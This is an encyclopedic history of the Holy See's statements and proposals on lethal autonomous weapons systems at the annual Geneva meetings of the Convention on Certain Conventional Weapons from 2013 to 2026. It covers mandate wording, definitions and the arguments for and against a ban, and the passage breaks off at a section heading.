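# The Holy See on autonomous weapons at the annual Geneva meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2013 to 2026

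## The convention, its annual meeting and the Holy See's place in it

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause more suffering than any military purpose requires. Its parties meet in Geneva once a year, usually in November. Since 2013 they have also discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Holy See, the central authority of the Catholic Church, is a party to the convention and has used the meetings since 2013 to press for limits on these weapons. The parties have never agreed to negotiate a treaty on them, and in November 2026 they settled for two more years of talks.

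### A framework with protocols attached

The convention's own articles deal with scope, membership and amendment, and its rules on weapons are in five annexed protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war (the unexploded shells and bombs left behind after fighting). A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can add the others later. If the parties ever made a treaty on LAWS inside the CCW, it would most likely be a sixth protocol.

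The case for working inside the CCW rests on its membership. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks on LAWS from 2024 to 2026, counted 128 parties in a 2025 briefing in New York, published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He pointed out that they include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. But the parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as the Associated Press noted in a report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

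The most important precedent for LAWS is the protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids using laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone else. The parties adopted it in October 1995, when several countries were developing such weapons but none had brought them into general service. People who later wanted LAWS banned took it as their model because it showed that the CCW could outlaw a weapon before armies depended on it.

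The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is good evidence that the CCW can act early, but much weaker evidence that it will do so when the major powers want the weapon. The ban is narrow, and armies gave up little by accepting it. A laser rangefinder that happens to blind a soldier stays lawful, since nobody designed it to do that. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a gun turret, and in den Bosch told his New York audience that many states, "if not all", were deeply interested in acquiring some of what AI and LAWS promise.

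### How a November meeting works

The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work and annotations* (2020) sets out an ordinary three-day meeting almost hour by hour. On the first morning the parties confirm a chairperson, the agenda and the rules of procedure, then hold a "general exchange of views", with three minutes for each delegation. They discuss finances that afternoon. On the second day they discuss the report of the expert group on LAWS, which has its own agenda item, and what should follow it. They then turn to emerging issues, including any working papers from delegations. The last afternoon is set aside for the final report.

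A delegation can give its view on LAWS in a general statement, in remarks under the LAWS item, or in a working paper. A three-minute speech is roughly 400 words, enough to state a position and perhaps one reason for it, so longer arguments tend to go into working papers. None of these statements or papers is binding. The meeting's only decisions are those in its final report, and any party can keep a sentence out of the report by objecting to it.

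About every five years, a Review Conference replaces the ordinary meeting. It lasts a week and splits its work between committees. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), one of the two main committees dealt with proposals for additional protocols that year. The 2026 conference also assigned LAWS to the equivalent committee.

The consensus rule also applies to procedure, and this has prevented the parties from holding full meetings. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, and the parties met in "informal mode", as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* for the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The next year three regional groups said that they could not find a candidate for the chair. Uganda's ambassador took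 the job on the understanding that the meeting would last one day, settle only administrative matters and have no general debate, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Reaching Critical Will reported that the meeting lasted 31 minutes.

### Writing a mandate, and choosing its verb

The parties to the convention created the expert talks on LAWS, and the talks continue only as long as the parties renew their mandate, the agreed text on what the experts may do.

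A renewal starts with the experts' report, which they too must adopt by consensus and which may recommend a next step. The parties debate that report at the November meeting. Delegations say what they want the experts to do next, then revise a draft paragraph until nobody objects. The paragraph goes into the meeting's final report, along with the number of meeting days, the rules of procedure, a deadline and a budget. If the parties cannot agree on a paragraph, the experts have no mandate for the following year. A delegation that finds the text too weak must therefore accept it or risk having no talks, which gives an advantage to the delegations that want the least from them.

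In November 2023 the annual meeting gave the group of experts ten days a year and told it to adopt its report by consensus and submit it to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. It asked the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". This was the group's first three-year mandate. The meetings of 2024 and 2025 did not need to reopen the wording and only had to set dates and costs.

Parties negotiating a mandate argue mostly about its verb. In 2013, the parties to the convention called for informal talks among experts, whose task was only "to discuss" the questions that new technology raised in this area, according to Digital Watch's overview, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This task did not require the experts to agree on anything. Three informal meetings were held from 2014 to 2016, and the chairpersons submitted the reports "under their own responsibility", in the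 words of the United Nations document of 2016, so no state had committed itself to their contents.

In 2016 the parties turned the informal meetings into a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party. *Diplomatic talks re-convene*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty, quotes the group's new task as "to explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The task now included agreement, but only on recommendations about options, not on rules. The Review Conference of December 2021 moved a little closer to rules by directing the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

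The 2023 wording went furthest. The group was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". Formulating elements meant writing parts of a document, not the whole of one. The "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration that nobody has to obey, and the last clause kept both readings open. States that wanted a treaty could read the task as drafting one, while states that opposed a treaty had conceded nothing. In den Bosch called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" and said that a legally binding instrument went beyond it. When he opened the group's last session in August 2026, he read out the task and added, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, "Nothing less, but also nothing more."

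The parties have never adopted the word "negotiate" in the expert group's mandate. It would commit them to working towards a text for states to sign and ratify. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria and Russia accepted the same report from the experts but then disagreed about the group's next mandate. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria asked for a "negotiation mandate" and argued that another "deliberative" one would settle nothing, while Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

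The verb "formulate" did not stop the experts from writing passages that already look like treaty law. The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains flat prohibitions, for example on using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate. The verb did limit the standing of those rules. Türkiye made this point on the final day of the expert talks. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that it could join the consensus because the text created no new legal obligations, and that in its view the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

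### The Holy See as a party

The Holy See, meaning the pope and the Church's central administration, is a legal person in international law. It is distinct from Vatican City State, the small territory that Italy recognised in the Lateran Treaty of 1929 so that the pope would not live under another government's jurisdiction. It is the Holy See that concludes treaties and exchanges ambassadors, and it did both in the decades before 1929, when it had no territory.

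The Holy See joined the CCW and its first four protocols, including the ban on blinding lasers, on 16 June 1997, according to the declaration it published when it also accepted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war (Holy See, 2005). It has no arsenal that these rules would affect, and it wrote in the declaration that it joined to encourage other countries to keep reducing the suffering that armed conflict causes. It has also acted as a full party in technical matters. In December 2002 it accepted an amendment to the convention's first article that extends the rules to civil wars, and attached its own declaration, as recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*).

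The Holy See was also using the November meeting to press for new limits on weapons before the debate on LAWS began. On 24 November 2005 Archbishop Silvano Maria Tomasi asked the parties to negotiate an instrument on anti-vehicle mines as early as possible. He again called for a moratorium on the use of submunitions, the small bomblets that cluster bombs scatter, and asked for "a specific mandate" to study them. The CCW never produced a protocol on cluster munitions, but a group of governments that included the Holy See negotiated a treaty outside it by 2008. The Holy See therefore entered the LAWS talks having seen that a separate process could produce a treaty when the CCW failed to reach consensus.

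The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations General Assembly since 1964. It can speak in debates and circulate documents there, but it cannot vote on resolutions, which the Assembly can adopt by majority. In the CCW, by contrast, it is a High Contracting Party, the convention's term for a party bound by it, and its objection would block a decision just as an American or Russian one would. This power is of limited use to a delegation that wants new rules, because blocking a weak mandate does not produce a stronger one.

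The head of the Holy See's mission in Geneva is called the Permanent Observer, a title that comes from the mission's status at the UN and not from the CCW. Tomasi held the post from 2003 until early 2016. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič succeeded him in February 2016 and left in June 2021. Pope Francis appointed Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu in December 2021, and Nwachukwu moved to a post in Rome in March 2023. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero took over in June 2023 and, according to Independent Catholic News (2025), appealed to governments at a meeting on the landmine treaty not to leave it. Specialist staff handle the files under the archbishops. In 2013 the disarmament attaché was Antoine Abi Ghanem, who presented that November's statement on the law and security website Just Security, in *Introduction to the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones*.

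### What counts as a LAWS

For most of these years the parties debated autonomous weapons without having defined them. As late as mid-2026, *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), stated that no commonly agreed definition existed. The closest to one was the working description in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. It covers a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only wounds people or destroys objects, despite the word "lethal" in the name.

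In den Bosch listed the points in dispute as existing defensive systems, the role of the operator, and the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons. A broad definition would cover missile defences that armed forces already rely on, while one limited to machines with no human involvement would cover almost nothing, because a person always switches the machine on. In den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has intervened, and answered "Probably not". Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection, argues that people help identify and select targets even in a genuinely autonomous system, because they limit in advance what it may attack. On this view, a definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work.

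The experts agreed on a text in September 2026. Before its adoption, the chair put on record how to read it. According to the United Nations transcript, he insisted on the words "is capable of" because the text concerns what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group had considered wording based on design purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. The blinding laser protocol, by contrast, depends entirely on what a weapon was designed for. Using capability instead makes the new description considerably wider. It covers a system that picks its own targets from a category. The chair distinguished that case from an attack on a specific group that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation.

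In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the July draft of this paragraph "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it. The chair called the paragraph a working characterization, and Türkiye accepted it as descriptive and open to later change. It is therefore a little strong to call it a definition, as Agence France-Presse did in reporting that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining LAWS (The Express Tribune, 2026).

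### The meetings and the texts, 2013 to 2026

| Year | Meeting | Head of the Holy See's mission |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ordinary, 14–15 November | Tomasi |
| 2014 | Ordinary, 13–14 November | Tomasi |
| 2015 | Ordinary, 12–13 November | Tomasi |
| 2016 | Fifth Review Conference, 12–16 December | Jurkovič |
| 2017 | Ordinary, 22–24 November | Jurkovič |
| 2018 | Ordinary, 21–23 November | Jurkovič |
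| 2019 | Ordinary, 13–15 November | Jurkovič |
| 2020 | Planned for 11–13 November, postponed | Jurkovič |
| 2021 | Sixth Review Conference, 13–17 December | Vacant; Nwachukwu named that month |
| 2022 | Ordinary, 16–18 November | Nwachukwu |
| 2023 | Ordinary, 15–17 November | Balestrero |
| 2024 | Informal mode, 13–15 November | Balestrero |
| 2025 | One day, 12 November, no general debate | Balestrero |
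| 2026 | Seventh Review Conference, 16–21 November | Balestrero |

The organisers postponed the 2020 meeting because of COVID-19, first until further notice and then into 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. The Review Conference made the next decision on the experts' mandate in December 2021.

The Holy See's texts are in several places. Official working papers and final reports are in the UN's document system and on UNODA's meeting pages, which also link to recordings. The Vatican's website has some of the speeches, including Tomasi's of 2005, and Reaching Critical Will collects statements as delegations deliver them. There is very little from 2025. The Holy See attended that year's meeting, but none of the nineteen working papers on the UN's list is from it, alone or jointly. A year later it submitted a position paper on LAWS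 to the Review Conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reported the submission the day after the conference closed.

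## 2013 to 2016: from first talks to a formal expert group

The Holy See did not yet address autonomous weapons at the CCW in November 2012. Tomasi (2012), in *Statement of Archbishop Tomasi on Conventional Weapons*, spent his whole speech on explosive weapons in towns and cities. In it, he argued that an attack can satisfy the legal rule of proportionality and still be unacceptable by the standards of human dignity, an argument his delegation later applied to LAWS.

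### A mandate to "start thinking"

Governments first debated autonomous weapons together on 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council. Several of the states that replied, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the subject. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was due to chair the CCW's meeting that November and signalled that he would propose a mandate to discuss it. In *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2014) counted 44 states that first spoke publicly on the subject in 2013. The Holy See was one of the later ones, speaking on 14 November, the day before the CCW decided on the mandate.

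In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) discussed LAWS in his opening paragraph and armed drones in almost all the rest. He said the two were distinct but raised much the same humanitarian concerns. He supported the chair's plan for "a mandate to start thinking about these important and urgent matters", but did not ask for a ban, a treaty or any particular kind of meeting.

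Tomasi's main argument was about moral judgement. Deciding whether someone lives or dies is a heavy responsibility for humans, but they can at least reason about right and wrong. An automated system responds to data as programmed and has no innate sense of right and wrong. He concluded that any trend towards automated warfare called for "great caution". He also argued that keeping a human operator in control of a drone is not enough, because operators need training, good information and time to think, which he doubted they always had. He cited a study in which nearly 30 percent of drone pilots suffered from burnout.

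He also argued that these weapons obscure who is accountable. It is unclear who answers for a violation when the pilot sits thousands of miles away, and it is hard to check that a government obeyed the law if it withholds the data on its strikes. Each targeting step that a program takes over makes it harder to assign blame for a bad strike.

Tomasi also warned that a side that could fight without endangering its own soldiers might be more willing to start a conflict, and that its commanders might accept strikes that put more civilians in danger. He added that drones were spreading, so any habits their first users formed would become precedents for everyone else.

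Only Tomasi's argument about moral judgement is really about autonomy. A cruise missile also keeps the side that fires it out of danger, and a government can hide its strike data whether a person or a program chose the target. This is why Tomasi could move so easily between drones and LAWS, but it is also a weakness, because his best argument against LAWS hardly applies to an ordinary drone, where a person does decide. *An urgent priority for humanity* (2015), by the British campaign group Article 36, separated the two subjects more cleanly. It described the concerns about drone strikes as "clearly distinct" from those about LAWS, while warning that the drones' sensors and target-recognition software pointed towards greater autonomy.

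On 15 November 2013 the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014. Its only task was discussion, which was all the Holy See had asked for.

### November 2014: an official record, and drones again

A year later the Holy See asked for slightly more. In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, Tomasi (2014) wanted the parties to renew the mandate and to bear in mind the importance of "preserving an official trace" of the statements, documents and debates. The UN was already putting national statements online, so he presumably meant a record with more official standing than online copies and a chair's personal summary.

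He also told the meeting that looking at LAWS only from the military side would be "artificially reductive", and that the parties needed scientific, legal, cultural, economic, ethical and humanitarian views as well. He hoped that this wider discussion would lead "eventually" to a decision on the necessary measures, but he did not say what those measures were. He described the subject as larger than the CCW, whose main concern is humanitarian law. This was awkward for a delegation that wanted the CCW to act, though it was consistent with the delegation's argument, which was never mainly about humanitarian law.

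The rest of the speech was about explosive weapons in populated areas and about drones. He argued that having a mandate on LAWS did not excuse the parties from discussing drones, which were already spreading and in use. He recalled that the Holy See had devoted its 2013 statement "exclusively" to armed drones. This is not quite right, since the 2013 speech opened with LAWS, endorsed the mandate on them, and was the Holy See's first public statement on LAWS. But his description shows where the delegation thought its emphasis had been.

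The parties called a second informal meeting for 13 to 17 April 2015. It was one day longer than the first but held on essentially the same terms, so the Holy See did not get a meeting record agreed by the states themselves.

### When the Holy See first called for a prohibition

Tomasi did not restate the Holy See's position on LAWS in November 2014 because, he said, the Holy See had already given it at the expert meeting in May. Campaigners took that position as a call for a ban. Wareham listed the Holy See with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan as the five that "explicitly called for a ban" at the May meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016) named nine supporters of a ban and dated the Holy See's support to 13 May 2014. The 2017 edition kept that date and listed nineteen supporters.

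Archbishop Tomasi's speech of 13 May 2014 did not explicitly call for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the full text, published in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he said that machines cannot replace humans in decisions over life and death and that "meaningful human intervention" must always be present. He urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had with blinding lasers. The laser protocol is a ban, so this comparison comes close to asking for another, but the body of the speech contains neither "ban" nor "prohibit".

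Tomasi called for a prohibition on 16 April 2015, at the second expert meeting. According to the text that Vatican Radio (2015) published, he told the experts that it was "wise to prohibit" systems with lethal capacity that escape effective human control, and he spoke of "the prohibition we advocate". This is the Holy See's earliest known call for a prohibition, so its 2018 call was not new. Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reported that the Holy See and a few others "continued to call for a ban" that week. The word "continued" reflects the earlier date that campaigners give for the Holy See's first call.

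The prohibition proposed in 2015 was unusual in scope because Tomasi objected to the combination of lethal force and possible loss of control, not to autonomy as such. The mission's longer paper, published in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a collection edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi (2021), explained that the prohibition would also cover merely automatic weapons if they could escape their operators' control. But the paper ended more cautiously than Tomasi had spoken, concluding that the risks were important enough "that we can envisage asking for" a prohibition.

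The Holy See had recommended a prohibition in 2015, and by April 2016 it had dropped its caution and was asking the parties to the CCW to adopt one. Jurkovič, who had just replaced Tomasi, presented a working paper titled *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In the accompanying speech, reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer*, he asked the CCW for a "courageous decision" to prohibit these weapons.

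### November 2015: a request for formal talks

The annual meeting of 12 and 13 November 2015 fell between those two expert meetings. The Holy See spoke once, in the general debate on the first day. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015) does not list the Holy See among the speakers in the next day's session on LAWS.

Two organisations that follow the CCW reported different requests from the speech. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) lists the Holy See with Austria, China, Ireland, Mexico and others among eleven parties that wanted more formal talks on LAWS, for example in a GGE, before the 2016 Review Conference. *Holy See*, a profile by the International Network on Explosive Weapons, says the delegation used that meeting to propose a GGE on explosive weapons in populated areas.

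The Holy See may well have asked for both, since it raised the two subjects together in 2014 and again in 2016. However, Reaching Critical Will may have counted a request about one subject as a request about the other. The 2015 request for a GGE on LAWS is therefore likely, but less certain than the positions in the speeches before and after it. Reaching Critical Will also did not name the Holy See among the countries that called for a ban at that meeting, although its list was not meant to be complete.

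The parties called a third informal meeting for 11 to 15 April 2016 rather than agreeing to formal talks. It had the same German chair, Michael Biontino, and nearly the same terms. The only change was that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference to consider. Campaigners complained that the mandate lacked ambition, but the change turned out to matter because it let the experts propose a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) themselves.

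### The objections, and how far the Holy See answered them

Russia was among the opponents of faster progress in November 2015, according to Reaching Critical Will. It supported more talks but thought it "premature" to make them official, since LAWS were a "virtual technology that does not have any operating models". Jurkovič's speech of April 2016 can be read as a reply to this case for waiting. He argued that states had mostly regulated weapons after a catastrophe, and gave nuclear and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions as examples.

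This is a good answer to the claim that there was no hurry, but a weaker one to the other half of the Russian objection, that states cannot write rules for a thing nobody can describe. The blinding-laser precedent does not help much here, because the parties knew what they were banning. The mission gave a better answer in its working paper of April 2016, which proposed classifying armed robots by how closely and for how long a person supervises them, how predictable their behaviour is, and how well the user knows the place where they operate. States can ask those questions about a machine that exists only on paper. In any case, the 2015 request was only for formal talks, a modest step that is hard to call premature.

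The United Kingdom argued that existing IHL was "appropriate and sufficient". The Holy See had two replies, which are in some tension. One was that machines cannot apply the law. The mission argued in 2016 that even a machine that could tell soldiers from civilians could not judge proportionality, which means weighing things that nobody can quantify. If so, existing law already forbids using such a machine wherever that judgement is needed, and the United Kingdom could accept the argument and still see no need for a treaty.

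The other reply was that obeying the law is not enough. Tomasi had told the experts in May 2014 that technical compliance, "even if possible", would still leave out the human involvement that a decision to kill requires. This answers the British objection directly, but on moral rather than legal grounds. The difficulty, as the legal scholar Diego Mauri points out in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is that the law does not oblige even a human soldier to spare a legitimate target out of compassion. A machine's lack of compassion therefore does not break any legal rule.

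Mauri's remedy is the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war that protects people under "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience" where the written rules are incomplete. Tomasi mentioned the "principle of humanity" in 2013 but did not name the clause or build a legal argument on it.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also criticized the argument from compassion at the May 2014 meeting. He told the experts that humans were "the weakest point in the kill chain" and that well-designed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers do and save civilian lives. He supported a moratorium but opposed a ban as premature. In its 2015 paper, the Holy See's mission took up the general point that soldiers, unlike programmed machines, commit abuses out of anger or revenge. It replied that an officer who is properly trained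 in the law and sensitive to human values can make war less barbaric. No doubt some officers can, but Arkin was comparing robots with soldiers as they actually behave, not with the best of them.

The Holy See's case on accountability became more modest and more convincing over time. In 2014 Tomasi spoke of an "accountability vacuum" that would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently responsible. In its 2015 paper, the Holy See conceded that final responsibility lies with the authority that put the machine into action, and quoted the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The remaining worry is practical. A commander can always blame a software bug or a jammed signal, and governments might come to like weapons that provide such excuses. Better records and stricter liability would address some of this without a ban, so accountability is a weaker ground for prohibition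 than moral judgement.

The United States objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", which many delegations wanted to build on. It called the phrase "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban, and preferred "human judgment". Israel called it too vague. The Holy See wanted a ban, so the American objection gave it no reason to avoid the phrase. Its 2016 working paper also made the idea precise. Human control of a robot counts as significant if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, if the user fully knows the surroundings and everyone in them, and if all the robot's possible behaviour is known in advance. This definition is a fair answer to Israel's objection, but it also supports the American view that the phrase amounts to a ban, because hardly any battlefield would meet these conditions.

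According to Wareham, the American delegation argued in May 2014 that weapons do not make decisions at all. People set the criteria, and the machine matches what it senses against them. Tomasi had described such a system in much the same way in 2013, as relying on its programming. Behind the choice of words, they disagreed about whether a judgement made in advance about a type of target can count as a judgement about the particular person the machine later finds.

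In 2015, the Holy See answered with an argument drawn from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. They called the ability to apply general knowledge to particular circumstances "prudence", and the mission argued that no algorithm can reproduce it, partly because a good judge must sometimes break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit. If this is right, criteria set beforehand cannot replace a person's judgment of the case itself. I think this is the Holy See's strongest argument, because it does not depend on soldiers being kind or on lawyers being unable to find someone to hold responsible. It will not persuade anyone who thinks careful criteria are good enough.

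### December 2016: "the least that the CCW can do"

The third expert meeting used its new power to recommend a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), leaving the decision to the Fifth Review Conference. Human Rights Watch (2016) had argued beforehand that the change of format mattered because a formal group would push states beyond talk and "create the expectation of an outcome".

Jurkovič spoke on the opening day, 12 December. LAWS came third in his speech, after incendiary weapons and explosive weapons in populated areas. In the text published by Vatican Radio (2016), he urged the parties to endorse the experts' recommendations and set up the GGE, "which is the least that the CCW can do". He asked them to give it enough time and resources to examine the issue and "to enter into honest negotiations". He also said that "prevention and prohibition are the best option", which he described as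 a position already stated repeatedly.

This went well beyond the speeches of 2013 and 2014, in which Tomasi had asked for neither negotiations nor a prohibition. But Jurkovič did not say that the negotiations should produce a legally binding instrument, which a prohibition would normally need. He also proposed no wording for the mandate and no deadline.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) also does not list the Holy See among the speakers when the committee responsible for LAWS debated the subject the next day. The Holy See had been absent from the speakers' list for the 2015 LAWS session as well. The collection edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi describes the mission as more active, working "from the beginning" with partner states, the Red Cross and campaigners to propose a strong mandate to negotiate a ban. That may be true of its private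 diplomacy, but in public it began by asking the parties to start thinking about the issue.

The conference created the GGE, to begin work in 2017. Acheson (2016) reported in *Need more than "slow but steady" when lives are at stake* that at least 19 states wanted negotiations on a prohibition. The group's mandate, however, was only to explore possible recommendations. Russia, which had called official talks premature thirteen months earlier, accepted this mandate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the new group as the "bare minimum", and Jurkovič had described it in similar terms before the parties agreed to it.

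## 2017 to 2021: the call for a ban and the first detailed proposal

### 2017: the expert group begins

The new GGE first met on 13 November 2017, nine days before the annual meeting. At that session, Jurkovič warned against giving robots an "electronic personality", meaning a legal status like a person's. In the speech, which Mauri quotes, he said that a machine is a set of circuits that cannot be morally responsible, and that to the machine a human being is "only a datum, a set of numbers among others".

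The Holy See spoke in the general exchange of views at the annual meeting. The United Nations final report does not list it among the 21 delegations that then discussed the expert group's work. The report does not summarise the speeches, and no text of the Holy See's has been found, so it is unknown whether it asked for a stronger mandate or a treaty that year.

The parties gave the group ten days in 2018, kept Amandeep Singh Gill of India as its chair and left its task as the Fifth Review Conference had written it. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had called for a ban during the experts' session, which brought Wareham's list of supporters to 22.

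### November 2018: prohibition before the weapons arrive

The Holy See spoke twice at the 2018 meeting, in the general debate on 21 November and under the LAWS item the next day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*. Gomes (2018), in *Holy See urges reduction of cruelty, human suffering in conflicts*, covered what was probably the first speech, though the article dates it to 22 November. That speech was mostly about incendiary weapons and about explosive weapons in cities, which Jurkovič called "weapons of mass displacement". He also expressed serious concern about LAWS and welcomed the growing agreement about the ethical and legal questions they raise.

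The second speech was about LAWS alone, and the fullest account of it is Crux's *Vatican official prohibit killer robots now before they become reality* (2018). The article includes an ICRC definition of LAWS as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can search for, identify, track and attack targets without human intervention. Crux does not attribute the definition to Jurkovič, and the reporter may have added it to explain the term. The definition is broader than the speech needs. The article also calls the land mine the first weapon of this kind, which would mean that LAWS had existed for generations, whereas Jurkovič wanted to stop them from becoming "the reality of tomorrow's warfare".

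He said that states had proposed various outcomes, but all assumed that countries must act together and that a human being must stay at the heart of decisions to injure or kill. He then called precaution and prevention "the only options that will ensure a sound and lasting outcome", because LAWS could irreversibly change the nature of warfare by detaching it from human agency. If so, waiting for evidence of harm is a poor policy, because by then nobody could undo the change. Abi Ghanem and Saldi (2021), both on the staff of the Geneva mission, make a similar historical point, that fascination with new technology has often outrun the development of conscience and humanitarian law.

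Pope Francis used almost the same words about irreversible change at the UN General Assembly in September 2020. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly*, this was his first explicit comment on these weapons.

Jurkovič also warned of an arms race and of more inequality and instability, and concluded that acting promptly was "an imperative duty". In an arms race, a government may build a weapon it would rather not have because it expects its rivals to build one. This is a good reason for a rule that binds everybody, but the rule would have to cover development as well as use. Wareham lists China among the countries that want a ban, but with an asterisk, because China would ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons and not their development or production. Under such a rule, states could keep racing to develop these weapons until one of them broke the ban in a war.

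### Which earlier ban?

Jurkovič asked the parties for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit LAWS, as the convention had done with "other types of weapons". Crux gives two examples, the ban on land mines and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither fits well because neither came from the CCW. The convention only restricted anti-personnel mines. The ban is in a separate 1997 treaty, which a group of governments negotiated after they lost patience with consensus, and which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs. The CCW's own precedent is its protocol banning blinding lasers, which no army yet relied on.

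Earlier bans worked best when armies could easily do without the weapon. Mauri describes the first formal ban, the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed small exploding rifle bullets. Other bullets disabled soldiers just as well and wounded them less severely, so governments lost nothing by giving up the exploding ones. Land mines were harder to give up, but by the 1990s they were visibly maiming civilians years after wars had ended, and many armies had decided they could manage without them. Mines are also physical objects that inspectors can count and watch being destroyed.

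LAWS do badly on all these points. Campaigners in 2018 could not cite many victims, and the large military powers expected real advantages from autonomy. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval.

Mauri also mentions a less encouraging precedent for the Church, the Second Lateran Council's ban on the crossbow in 1139. The crossbow was effective and reduced the need for skilled soldiers, since it took so little training that a peasant could shoot down a knight. The ban was only temporary. LAWS are more like the crossbow than the exploding bullet.

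The mine treaty offers some hope, since it shows that willing governments can make a rule without the great powers. But those governments negotiated the treaty outside the CCW, and Jurkovič was asking the CCW itself to act.

The meeting did not take up his appeal. It continued the expert group for 2019 and gave it seven days of formal sessions, three fewer than the year before. El Salvador and Morocco called for a ban on the same day as his speech, bringing the number of countries that had done so to 28. On the last day, when the parties went through the final report, Russia spoke 14 times and the Holy See did not speak, according to Reaching Critical Will's list. That debate covered the whole report, not only LAWS, but this stage is also the last chance to change a mandate's wording.

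### 2019: no statement, and eleven principles

The Holy See attended the November 2019 meeting but apparently did not speak. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists no statement from it under any item. The United Nations' *2019 Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2019) does not include it in the speaker log for the morning of 14 November, when the parties finished discussing LAWS. There is therefore no request about the mandate or a treaty to compare with the outcome. The Holy See last addressed the experts that year in March, when it argued that law depends on a responsible person whom a court can punish and require to make amends.

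The silence was odd because the parties were settling the mandate for the next two years. *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (Acheson 2019) described a clash between governments that wanted to prevent humanitarian harm and those that resisted any limits on their weapons. Wareham reports that Russia and the United States opposed both a treaty and political measures, arguing that existing law was enough. Russia spoke 17 times in the debate on the final report. The parties eventually gave the group ten days in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021 to recommend, by consensus, how to clarify and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for LAWS. Such a framework could be a treaty or a list of good practices.

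The meeting also endorsed eleven guiding principles, which the United Nations (2019) printed as an annex to the final report. The experts had agreed on most of them a year earlier, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) noted, and then added one on how people and machines should interact. Several match what the Holy See had been telling the experts, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that policy should not treat the technology as if it were human. The latter is close to Jurkovič's warning about electronic personality.

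But the eleven principles are not binding and do not prohibit anything, so a government could endorse them all and go on building autonomous weapons. Under the first, international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, as governments opposed to a treaty had argued all along. Under others, states should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology and should consider how it might help armies comply with humanitarian law.

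### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

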